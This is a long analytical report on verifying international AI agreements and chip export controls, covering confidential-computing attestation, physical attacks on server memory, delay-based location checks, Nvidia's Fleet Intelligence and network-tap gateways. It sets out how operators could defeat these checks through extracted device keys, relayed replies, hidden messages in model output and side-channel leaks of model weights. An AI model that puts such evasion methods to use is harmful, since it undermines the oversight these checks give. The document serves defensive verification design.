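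Nvidia's newer Blackwell system also encrypts the direct links between AI chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). This helps inspectors because large training runs need many linked chips, and Gu and colleagues could test only one H100 at a time. A remote party receives one signed report from the server processor and another from the AI chip.

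They found that the H100's protected mode hides nearly all of its control registers, which hold settings the server could otherwise read. But 1,042 fields still returned values, and Nvidia hasn't published what they are for. The server could also see unencrypted labels on some commands, and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop those commands. The team reported these weaknesses to Nvidia. None of them exposes the device key.

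The system is supposed to withstand an attacker who installs other firmware or pulls the chip out of the server. It doesn't cover attackers who open the chip's package to probe the circuits, though Gu and colleagues expect this to be difficult and likely to ruin the chip. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that designers build protected areas of this kind to resist software attacks, so customers have to judge the building's physical security separately. In the commercial product, the cloud company provides that security with locks and guards, which an inspector can't rely on if the cloud company is the suspect.

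### A state with the chips in its own building

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that present chips, and probably the next generation, aren't secure enough to verify rules against a determined state. The argument is based partly on the industry's record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security features. The count is ambiguous evidence because a company that looks harder finds more flaws. But Intel said its own staff found all 21 of the hardware flaws it discovered that year, and experts interviewed for the paper said chip companies rarely invite leading outside laboratories to attack their products.

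The paper's other reasons would apply even to a careful company. Security features can slow a chip down or delay its release, so companies have a commercial reason to skimp on them. The state may control the designers and factories as well as the building. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in the circuit after selling the chip. The paper estimates that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. At the price in the Super Micro case, replacing the entire mid-2026 stock of about 31 million H100-equivalents would cost about $560 billion.

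Phones give some reason to hope that chips can be secured against their owners. An iPhone's owner has the device in hand and may want to remove its restrictions, much as a state holding AI chips may want to tamper with them. Public methods for removing iPhone restrictions were common in the early 2010s, but by 2024 they worked only on phones that had not been updated for several years. However, a state could spend far more than a phone owner and keep its method secret. The paper acknowledges that existing chips might turn out to be secure enough.

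### Attacks on current servers

Later findings support the paper's warning about physical access. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that recovers secret keys from servers with Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. The equipment cost under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. Earlier attacks of this kind worked only on servers with an older type of memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 among the affected products.

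The attack also undermines Nvidia's attestation, although the keys come from the server processor. With those keys, an attacker can pretend that an AI job is running in a protected area when it isn't. The attack would probably affect an inspector less if they checked the AI chip's signature on a separate, trusted computer, because the server's key can't sign for the AI chip. But the inspector still wouldn't know what software the server was running.

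In 2026, a team from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed another attack, DDRop, which uses equipment that cost under $200. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the attack can take full control of a protected area on Intel TDX and forge attestation. The effect on AMD SEV-SNP is more limited. The attacker needs control of the server's software and brief physical access, both of which a data centre's owner already has.

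Intel and AMD responded to both findings by saying that they don't promise their products will resist physical attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) adds that the company plans no fix for TEE.fail. This position is defensible for cloud customers, who mostly fear hackers and can choose a cloud company with good guards. But it leaves the manufacturers making no claim to stop the attacker a treaty inspector is most likely to face.

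The prices cover parts but not expertise, though the next attacker will need less expertise because both teams have published their designs. For the affected servers, a value of k much below 1 would be hard to justify against a state. The AI chip's own key is probably better protected, since the chip's memory is inside the same package as the processor and none of these attacks took the key from an Nvidia chip.

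### One exposed key or a flaw in every chip

Someone who extracts the device key from one AI chip can forge reports for that chip. To hide 314 H100s, enough for a run of 10^25 operations in a year, the owner has to extract 314 keys. If each attempt took a technician two days and one in ten destroyed the chip, the job would take about three technicians a year and destroy 35 chips. These rates are guesses, but they illustrate how giving every chip a different key adds work for each chip the owner wants to hide.

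Remote attestation helps only if inspectors keep a register that links each key to one chip, and reject any key used for more than one. If they accept any signature from a genuine Intel processor, for example, someone who extracts one key can use it to sign reports for any number of servers.

A flaw in the design or firmware is worse than a few extracted keys because every chip of the model has it. The extracted keys make the check useless for only a few chips, but a shared flaw can reduce q in the sampling formula to zero for all of them at once. If an owner can exploit the flaw through software, doing so on 10,000 chips may take little more effort than on one. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a firmware flaw in some Zen 5 processors that an attacker with administrator rights could exploit without physical access. AMD has released or scheduled fixes.

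Inspectors may also learn late about a flaw shared by many chips. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a flaw in the security processor of several lines of server processors, which an attacker needs physical access to exploit. AMD fixed it even though it fell outside what the product promises to protect against. The first fixes came out in November 2025, but AMD didn't publish the advisory until August 2026. Such delays give customers time to update before attackers learn of the flaw, but an inspectorate would need confidential warning to know which reports to distrust in the meantime.

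### How to make the reports harder to forge

Experts interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* often recommended a dedicated security module, a part of the chip that handles only security and is therefore simpler to protect. The paper says Nvidia's chips lack one. Gu and colleagues describe something close to it in the H100, a small processor built for confidential computing that alone has access to the device key. But this processor also decrypts data, clears memory and helps launch jobs, so it is not simple. Even a dedicated module would not guarantee security. One of the experts said researchers had broken every such module they got hold of.

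Better protection for the link between a server's processor and its memory would address the 2025 and 2026 attacks more directly. Intel acknowledges that its standard memory encryption gives limited secrecy against someone with physical access and doesn't ensure that data read back from memory is unaltered and current. Intel also offers a mode with stronger checks for alteration. DDRop exploits a hardware weakness that a simple software update can't remove, so full protection would probably have to wait for new processors, and servers already in use would remain exposed.

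If inspectors know that a key is exposed, Nvidia can revoke its certificate, and reports that depend on that certificate will then fail the check. But exposure is hard to detect, because an owner who has extracted a key will keep that secret. Two simultaneous reports from the same key would be a strong clue, but a careful owner would avoid producing them.

Revocation can also hurt honest owners. The fused key is permanent, so a chip whose device certificate Nvidia has revoked can't simply receive a new identity. If Nvidia revoked the certificate for a whole model, every chip of that model would lose the ability to report. A firmware flaw is easier to repair because the signing key depends on the firmware's measurements. An update produces a new key, and inspectors can refuse reports from the old version. Updating doesn't help if the attacker has the fused secret.

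Spot inspections don't depend on the keys. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends random inspections for physical traces unless the chip's start-up checks are fully tamper-proof, and suggests cameras that would show signs of tampering. An attack that needs extra equipment inside a server may leave marks, and somebody has to be in the room to install it.

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 chips have been attacked, and inspectors examine 230 chips and their servers, recognising half of the attacked ones they draw. That inspection alone has a 68% chance of finding an attacked chip. Adding it to attestation at k = 30% raises the overall chance of detection from 70% to 90%. A clean result from both lowers a 20% suspicion to about 2%, compared with 7% for attestation alone. A modest number of visits is therefore worth keeping even if every chip reports daily. The gain disappears if the attack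 leaves no trace, or if the owner can remove the equipment before inspectors arrive and still use the extracted keys.

### When a chip stops reporting

A chip that stops reporting may be broken, unplugged or on its way to another country, and attestation can't distinguish these cases. Neither Nvidia nor Intel guarantees that a chip will always respond, because whoever runs the server can cut it off. Google's security review of Intel TDX 1.5 gives this reason for leaving availability out of the product's security goals. Inspection rules therefore have to specify in advance how long a chip may go without reporting and what the owner must do after that.

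A reasonable rule might allow a few days for network faults and planned maintenance. After that, the owner would have to reconnect the chip or present it for inspection, and a chip the owner couldn't produce would count as missing. If the owner only had to say the chip was broken, a smuggler could defeat the system by unplugging chips before shipping them.

With such a rule, inspectors can sample from a much shorter list, the chips that have stopped reporting. Suppose 2% of the 10,000 chips break in a year, and the owner also diverts 100 working chips and calls them broken. Of the 300 chips that are now silent, 100 are missing. If inspectors ask to see six of the 300 at random, they have a 91% chance of picking at least one missing chip. Sampling from the whole site, they would need 230 checks for about the same chance.

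The owner could respond by presenting scrap chips in place of the diverted ones. A dead chip can't sign a report, so inspectors can't use its device key to identify it, and a serial number on the package may be easy to copy. Inspectors would need another record from the factory, such as a photograph of marks on the package that nobody can reproduce. Comparing failure rates is less reliable. If an owner of 100,000 chips falsely reported 314 failures, the yearly total would rise from 2,000 to 2,314, which might look like an ordinary bad year.

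The control could also give owners a reason to keep their chips reporting. FlexHEG would do this by blocking chips that go three months without an update, and Petrie and colleagues suggest making the interval adjustable. A chip diverted just after an update would keep working until the next one was due. In three months, about 1,300 H100s could finish a run of 10^25 operations. If updates were due weekly, finishing the same run before the deadline would take more than 16,000.

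A short deadline also gives more power to whoever issues the updates or licences. A government might fear that a rival would switch off its data centres in a crisis, or that a long network failure would shut them down. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a compromise in which a few known chips belonging to the owner approve the licences, while inspectors monitor all communication with those chips. The inspectors would see every renewal but couldn't refuse one. The owner would want spare licensing chips in a secure place, in case somebody sabotaged the first set.

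## Checking a chip's location by signal delay

A signed report shows that a particular chip responded, but not where the chip was. Inspectors can calculate the chip's maximum distance by timing the response, because no signal travels faster than light. This would be most useful for export controls, since moving a legally exported chip across another border can be smuggling.

AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that people can fake GPS signals, which also often fail to get through data-centre walls. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 proposal from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes delay-based checks as the most promising approach.

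### What a fast reply rules out

The inspector needs "landmark" servers at known locations. A landmark sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it with its device key, and the landmark records how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond and have to travel both ways, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most about 100 km of distance. If t is the round-trip time in milliseconds, the chip's greatest possible distance in kilometres is

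D = 100t

If a chip declared in Singapore replies to a landmark in the same city in 3 milliseconds, it is within 300 km of the landmark. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there over fibre takes at least 26 milliseconds, and any faster reply rules Shenzhen out. Officials can therefore "rule out that the chip is further away", as Erich Grunewald says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

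A slow reply proves much less. If it takes 40 milliseconds, the chip may be in Shenzhen or in Singapore behind a congested network. An owner can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster, so the owner of a chip in Shenzhen can hide its location but can't produce a reply fast enough to prove that it is in Singapore. A second landmark in Hong Kong could provide direct evidence of smuggling, though a careful smuggler would delay or block replies to it. If the chip answers that landmark in 3 milliseconds, it is within 300 km of Hong Kong and can't be in Singapore.

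The 100 km rule assumes ordinary glass fibre. Radio signals and light in newer hollow fibres travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a state could build a faster link to pass on the landmark's messages. A cautious inspector would therefore allow 150 km for each millisecond of the round trip. The table uses approximate distances to show how quickly a reply must arrive under each assumption.

| Landmark in | Place to rule out | Distance | Limit with ordinary fibre | Cautious limit |
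|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17 ms |
| Singapore | Southern tip of Hainan | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Hanoi | Nearest part of the Chinese border | 140 km | 1.4 ms | 0.9 ms |
| Any city | A second data centre nearby | 10 km | 0.1 ms | 0.07 ms |

A chip in Singapore is easy to check, because its reply can arrive several milliseconds later than usual and the test can still rule out China. For a chip in Hanoi, one extra millisecond of delay could change the result.

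The time the chip spends signing adds to the measured delay. If signing takes 5 milliseconds, the inspector can't rule out that a chip next to the landmark is up to 500 km away. Subtracting those 5 milliseconds is risky, because an owner who found a way to sign in 1 millisecond could keep the chip 400 km farther away than the inspector calculates. Cryptographers avoid this problem by having the device send a simple reply immediately and sign a record of the exchange afterwards. The quick reply has to depend on a secret in the chip, because otherwise a helper in Singapore could send it.

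### Late replies and false alarms

Network congestion makes chips at their declared location look further away than they are. If 5% of replies from a site with 10,000 chips arrive too late, checking each chip once a day produces 500 false alarms a day. The inspector can reduce this by timing each chip several times and keeping only the fastest reply. If each check uses five attempts with independent delays, all five are late about three times in ten million, which means about one false alarm a year for the whole site.

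Repeating the check doesn't help a smuggler, because a chip in Shenzhen can never answer over ordinary fibre in under 26 milliseconds. But five attempts within a second may all run into the same congestion, so the inspector should spread them over hours or days. Spreading them out won't help if the network always sends the site's traffic on a long detour. The inspector then needs a landmark closer to the site or a different connection.

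A landmark with the wrong recorded location is worse than a slow network, because it can make a chip's true location look impossible. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), a paper on checking rented AI chips without trusting the cloud company, describes such an error. Of the 169 landmarks that responded, one reported a round trip of less than a millisecond, although its registered location was too far away for that to be possible. The paper attributes this to a wrong entry in the operator's records and discards the reading because it conflicts with the others. An inspectorate that ran its own landmarks could avoid most such mistakes.

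The paper combines measurements from many landmarks by drawing a circle around each, with a radius equal to the farthest the signal could have travelled in the measured delay. The chip must be where all the circles overlap, so a claimed location outside any one of them is false. This works well for disproving a claim, but the overlap can be too large to show precisely where the chip is.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy of signal-delay checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At 100 km per millisecond, 32 km corresponds to about a third of a millisecond. This is enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but not to tell apart two data centres on the same industrial estate. A buyer could move chips to an unlisted building across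 town and still pass the check. That is a serious problem for a treaty inspector who needs to know which building to enter, though it matters little for export rules that only concern which country the chips are in.

### Nvidia's own location software

Nvidia introduced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), a small open-source program on each server collects operating data and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that the tool uses this data and signal delay to check whether a chip is where it should be.

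On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require non-US "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) to use the Fleet Intelligence tool. Martin (2026) notes in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool is free. It is meant to let customers show US officials what chips they have and where. Nvidia also plans to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery, but according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, it has announced no penalty for customers who refuse to cooperate.

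Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, but no outsider has checked that number. It is about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count, which includes other makers' chips. Nvidia hasn't given a start date for the requirement or explained how it will verify locations during a government audit. It also hasn't published a false-alarm rate or the share of moved chips that the tool would detect.

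The tool works with H100s and other Hopper-generation chips, but supports signed reports only from the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Without a signature, the owner of an older chip could send false data from any computer in the right country. This gap is large, since Epoch AI assumes that only about half the chips smuggled to China in 2025 were Blackwells. Nvidia's software seems to be the cause, because H100s can sign reports and Transformer says developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on them.

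### A key in Singapore and a chip in Shenzhen

If somebody extracts the device key from a chip, a cheap computer in Singapore can use it to sign the landmark's random number while the chip works in Shenzhen. The signature is valid and the reply arrives quickly, but the inspector learns only where the key is. Adding landmarks doesn't help, because they all measure the distance to that computer.

Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), propose identifying the chip by its hardware instead. Small manufacturing differences make chips of the same model behave differently. An inspector could measure a chip's behaviour when it is new, then measure it again later and compare the results. To pass the check while the chip is in Shenzhen, the owner would need a device in Singapore that behaves like it, which is much harder to arrange than copying a key.

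Tee and Happel report recognising previously measured chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. Even a perfect score in 100 trials would be compatible with an error rate of nearly 3%. At a site with 10,000 chips, an error rate of 1% would cause 100 genuine chips to fail each round of checks. Temperature, ageing or a firmware update might also change a chip's behaviour, so inspectors would need tests over months of real use.

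False matches could also let an owner hide that a chip is missing. If one chip in 1,000 can pass for a given missing chip, an owner with 10,000 chips has about ten that could stand in for it. Inspectors could limit this by testing every chip at the same moment, because a chip can't respond for both itself and a missing one. The owner would then need at least as many chips as are on the list, unless a computer could imitate the fingerprint.

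Inspectors also have to connect the fingerprint to the timing. If measuring it takes a second and that time varies by 50 milliseconds, the chip in Shenzhen could do the work and send the result through Singapore. Inspectors couldn't distinguish the extra 26 milliseconds from the normal variation. A fingerprint would therefore have to be quick to measure or take almost exactly the same time on each attempt.

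### Chips that are switched off

A chip in a warehouse or a shipping container doesn't respond to a location check, and many smuggled chips may never run at the address on the licence. In the Super Micro case, a check would have helped only if each chip had to report from the declared country within a fixed time after delivery. The replicas in the warehouse could not have met that requirement.

Such a deadline has to allow for shipping, customs and building work. A deadline of 60 days would give a smuggler that long to move the chips. The check would still reveal the loss much sooner than the prosecutors did, but the chips would probably already be in China. They would keep working there unless they also had a control that disabled them.

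### What location shows about the user

A reply from Singapore doesn't show who is using the chip. The user could be a local hospital or an AI company in Beijing that rents the chip over the internet. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore treats the chip's location, user and use as three things that officials have to verify separately.

Renting is a practical alternative to smuggling, and the November 2026 US export rule also covers large rentals to Chinese companies. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, explains that an operator may need a licence even for chips it already has if it starts using them for such a rental. A location check would give the same result before and after that change, so officials would need customer records, payments and contracts to notice it.

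By contrast, evidence from finished AI models may show which type of chip was used to train them, but not where the chips were. The research group UnemploymentLabs examined Chinese models whose weights are public, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3.1, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*. Training starts from random weights, and the chip divides the work of generating them among its processing blocks. Hopper chips have 132 of these blocks, while Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, and the researchers say the number leaves a recognisable statistical pattern in the weights. They conclude that the developers used Blackwells, but they can't tell whether those chips were smuggled into China or rented legally abroad.

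### The case for and against the Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, days after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the vote was 42 to 0. According to the article, the committee's version doesn't force companies to install location tracking, and it lets the Commerce Secretary waive some of the rules if they would harm US competitiveness.

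The text that Rehman quotes gives Commerce up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Signal-delay checks are one option, but on-site audits or inventories also count. Commerce decides which to require, so the Act could become law without any chip having to undergo a signal-delay check. Manufacturers would also have to report credible information about diverted chips, as Asianet Newsable notes.

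The measure was not yet law as of early December 2026, but it was due to be included in the annual defence bill. Eastland reports that negotiators made few changes to the measure and that Congress has passed the defence bill every year for the last half century.

Supporters argue that the technology is cheap and already exists. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says companies have used similar checks commercially for years. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, complains that the US does not know where its most important chips go. CSET's Jacob Feldgoise told Marketplace (2025) that built-in location tracking may also make smugglers less likely to try.

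Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that people can easily disable location checks or route them through other computers. Routing defeats a check that looks only at internet addresses. Unless the owner also has the signing key, though, a check that requires a timed and signed reply will show the delay the detour adds. Disabling the check works against both kinds, so the rules have to treat a long silence from a chip as a reason to investigate.

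Hoefer also argues that location beacons would be a security risk and could reveal sensitive sites. The security risk depends on how manufacturers build the feature, since new firmware can contain new flaws. The risk of revealing sites seems smaller for delay checks, which could disclose only a chip's general location, according to Scher and Thiergart. But foreign buyers may not care about this difference, and some might choose chips from a country that doesn't track them.

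Nvidia's public slogan has been "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, responds in *The Chip Security Act* that the Act forbids such features. But the passage it quotes only bars reading the Act as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders the chip's operation, such as a kill switch, so a manufacturer could still add one voluntarily.

The feasibility of the checks should now be less controversial. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account, which is based on conversations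 rather than documents and which Nvidia didn't confirm. Less than three weeks later, the company announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence abroad. Now that Nvidia plans to require location checks of customers, it is hard to argue that they are infeasible, though its tool hasn't yet been shown to withstand a determined smuggler.

Hoefer's objection about compliance costs is harder to dismiss. Honest companies would have to install the software and explain false alarms, while some smugglers would switch to renting chips. He would rather put the effort into vetting customers and supervising resellers. But officials can do both, and a list of chips that have failed to report would help them decide which customers and resellers to check first.

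### Where to send the inspectors

Kyle Miller and Jacob Feldgoise of CSET compared signal-delay checks with physical inspections in a 2026 cost-benefit analysis. They found the delay checks more cost-effective and concluded that the best system would probably combine them with a few inspections.

Suppose that ten out of 1,000 foreign data centres have sent most of their chips to China, and that an agency can make 50 visits a year. If it chooses the sites at random, it will visit one of the ten about once every two years.

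Now suppose every site has to pass a location check. Eight of the ten diverted sites fail, and the other two pass because they have stolen keys. About 30 honest sites also fail, for reasons such as a broken connection or badly routed traffic. The agency can visit all 38 or so sites that failed. If its inspectors can recognise a missing or fake server, they find eight diversions in a year.

This depends on keeping false alarms rare. If 20% of honest sites failed the check instead of 3%, the list would have about 206 sites, and 50 visits chosen at random from it would find only about two diversions. The agency could do better by timing the chips again before sending inspectors, and by starting with sites where many chips stopped responding at once.

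In the version with 38 suspicious sites, the agency has 12 visits left for the 962 sites that passed. If it picks them at random, each of the two sites with stolen keys has only about a 1% chance of a visit. Informants and trade records would be a better way to choose, because they can point to a site even when all its chips appear to be in the right place.

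## Monitoring devices outside the chip

Signed reports and location checks depend on a secret key inside the chip, and the owner may be able to extract that key. Inspectors could instead treat the chips as untrustworthy and monitor the cables that carry their data. A cluster of AI chips is of little use unless data and instructions can get in and results can get out. Most of this traffic travels over optical fibre, where inspectors can install a network tap, a device that copies or records what passes through a cable.

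*Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that separate devices avoid the worst problems of securing the chips themselves. A tap can be much simpler than an AI chip. The two sides could develop it together, publish the design, scan every device and take a random sample apart. They could also add taps to existing data centres. The main drawback is imprecision, because measurements taken outside the chip give only indirect evidence of what it did. The paper therefore describes this approach as best suited to agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared computing.

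### At the edge of the data centre or inside it

Taps are cheapest where the data centre connects to outside networks. Cankaya calculates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that 256 H100-generation chips answering customers' requests send out less than one gigabit per second, which an ordinary network card can handle. Even if the real traffic were 100 times this estimate, the tap hardware for a site with 200,000 chips would cost about $885,000, or about 0.01% of the cost of the data centre.

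Chips exchange far more data with each other than with the outside world, so taps inside the data centre could record only samples of most of this traffic. Cankaya estimates that the taps would cost 0.2% to 1.5% of the data centre's total cost. Many of the shortest links are copper, which inspectors can't tap with a simple optical splitter. Some of Google's clusters connect more than 9,000 chips in a single unit, so taps between units could miss an entire frontier training run inside one.

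### How the gateway records traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway that sits at the edge of the data centre and works in five steps.

1. **Cleaning.** Every packet of data has header fields, such as port numbers, that the operator could use to spell out a hidden message. The gateway overwrites them with random numbers. The operator and the inspectors each commit to a number before revealing it, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side can choose the result. It also sends packets on a fixed schedule to limit messages hidden in their timing.
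2. **Hashing.** The gateway computes a hash of the contents of each group of packets. The inspectors get only the hash, and the operator keeps the contents.
3. **Cross-checking.** A glass splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the gateway sends to the inspectors. The operator recomputes the hashes to confirm that no business secrets are leaking out.
4. **Challenge.** Later, the inspectors pick hashes at random. For each one, the operator has to send the contents, the inputs and the declared model to a secure facility.
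5. **Re-running.** The facility confirms that the contents match the hash. It then runs the declared model on the declared inputs and checks that the output is the same.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors, but both have to trust the splitters, which are pieces of fused glass that an inspector can examine under a microscope. Cankaya's working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026) applies the same idea to the secure facility. At least three separate computer systems would each repeat the check, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. No result would leave the facility unless the systems agreed. They could have ordinary AI chips do the heavy computation without showing them the output the operator had claimed, so a sabotaged chip couldn't just copy it.

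Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the operator of 100,000 chips would have to store about 1.3 billion gigabytes of data a year. They assume that the chips together produce 200 million tokens (word fragments) a second, each wrapped in about 200 bytes of formatting. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic, since the operator could compress the data or leave out formatting that it can reconstruct.

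Hashing very short pieces of text would not keep them secret, because inspectors could hash every likely phrase and look for a match. To prevent this, Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each packet or computing each hash over many packets.

### Re-running 300 units of work

The hashes prevent the operator from changing the records after learning which ones the inspectors have picked. But the operator can still lie about where the data came from, for example by attributing a forbidden model's output to a permitted one. Suppose the operator declares a million units of work in a month, and 10,000 of these declarations (1%) are false. If the facility re-runs 300 units chosen at random and recognises every false one, the chance of finding at least one is

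1 − 0.99^300 = 95.1%

The operator can lower the chance of detection by packing the same forbidden work into fewer, larger units. If 1,000 units are false instead of 10,000, the chance falls to 26%, and the facility has to re-run about 3,000 units to get back to 95%. The table shows the chance of detection with 300 re-runs, including cases where the facility recognises only some of the false units it examines.

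| False units in a million | Recognises every false unit | Recognises half | Recognises one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 14% | 3% |
| 100 | 3% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Inspectors can counter the packing of false work into a few large units by making each unit's chance of selection proportional to the computation it used. If the false units account for 1% of all computation, 300 draws have a 95% chance of including at least one, however few there are. This requires a reliable measure of how much computation each unit used.

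Random re-running would also probably miss a lie confined to a tiny part of the record. For example, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes operators "glueing" together records from different training runs to look like one run, so that only the joins are false. The paper therefore recommends running a low-compute test on every stretch of training, such as looking for abrupt jumps in the model's weights.

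Even a small percentage of requests can be a large number. *A system overview* considers 200,000 chips that handle about 17 billion requests a day. If 11,000 random checks find nothing, inspectors can be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules, but that could still be nearly five million a day. That many requests would hardly matter for a limit on total computing, because they are the work of about 56 chips, but even a handful might be too many for a ban on using AI to help design weapons.

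### When the second run doesn't match

Running the same model twice doesn't always produce exactly the same output, because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip handles together. As with Shavit's training records, the facility may therefore have to accept near matches. Some false units will then pass, as in the right-hand columns of the table, and all of them will pass if the operator has a method that always stays within the tolerance.

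Demanding a closer match would make honest operators fail more often. Even with a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, a daily audit of 300 units produces about 11 false alarms a year.

The tolerance also lets the operator hide messages by choosing between outputs that would all pass. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry about 0.1 bits per token. If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens a second and the operator controlled all the output, that would be 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, but the researchers consider hidden messages by far the largest remaining leak through the gateway.

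Exact re-running would close this leak, but the operator would have to record the software versions, how the work was divided among chips, and how many requests were processed together. Cankaya and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software for one of its large models that always gives identical results. Cankaya has also reproduced the exact arithmetic of a much smaller model, Qwen3 4B, in software.

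A commenter on *A system overview* objected that exact repetition depends on every part of the software, so any update could break it. Cankaya replied that exact repetition is already normal when a finished model answers requests. The commenter accepted this but still considered training much harder. Cankaya suggests starting with finished models and relying on later audits of newly trained ones until inspectors can verify training itself. An agreement that limits training would therefore need other checks for now.

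### Data that goes around the taps

The hashes are a complete record only if all the data passes through the gateway. An operator might try to send some of it by radio, sound or power line, or have somebody carry it out on a storage device. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, argues that inspectors should aim to limit hidden channels to a few kilobits per second rather than stop every leak.

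Smuggling out a model with 70 billion one-byte weights at 5 kilobits per second would take about three and a half years. That rate is also far too slow for chips in different places to train a model together in the usual way. MIRI proposes metal enclosures, power filters, sensors and jamming, together with guards and unannounced inspections. It estimates that the equipment would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for every eight racks of chips, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks.

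The estimate leaves out guards and inspections. Taking ten racks apart could destroy $40 million of hardware at the survey's price of $4 million per rack. If 10% of the racks contained a hidden transmitter and inspectors always recognised it, they would have a 65% chance of finding at least one in a sample of ten. If only 1% of the racks contained one, the chance would be less than 10%.

A limit of a few kilobits per second is reasonable protection against theft of a large model, but it still allows a lot of text out. At 5 kilobits per second, 54 megabytes could leave each day, or roughly nine million words. A hidden job could send out a short piece of code almost immediately. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that inspectors also need to check how the chips' time is used.

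Devices outside the chips can measure their power use. If the declared work explains only part of it, the chips may be doing something else, although *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that an operator could inflate the declared work to cover the difference. Inspectors can also send enough random data to fill a cluster's memory, leaving no space for a hidden model, and then ask for random pieces back to check that the data is stored there. *A system overview* estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory and hours for the built-in drives, which seems practical as an occasional check but too disruptive to run all the time.

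The enclosures also don't stop messages hidden in the model's output, which the gateway lets through. At 40 megabits per second, that leak would be 8,000 times as large as the 5-kilobit limit. Exact re-running therefore seems more urgent than better shielding.

### Objections and replies

The most basic objection is that nobody has built the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, but the 100,000 chips in their example would send out about 320 gigabits per second. Many of the parts exist. The German stock exchange uses dozens of commercial taps to record trading, and researchers at Rice University have built a device that cleans packet headers at high speed. But these systems were designed on the assumption that everyone trusts whoever runs them. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. An engineering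 company, Amodo Design, is working on taps and has begun experimenting with filling memory. MIRI's defences also haven't been tested together, and its cost estimate comes from a three-week study.

An extra cable that bypasses the gateway would defeat the scheme, so inspectors have to check the wiring. *A system overview* therefore calls for continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, the taps' cables and everyone who goes inside. Tracing a cable is much easier than examining a chip's transistors, but a large data centre has many cables, and the draft doesn't explain how inspectors would secure the initial installation.

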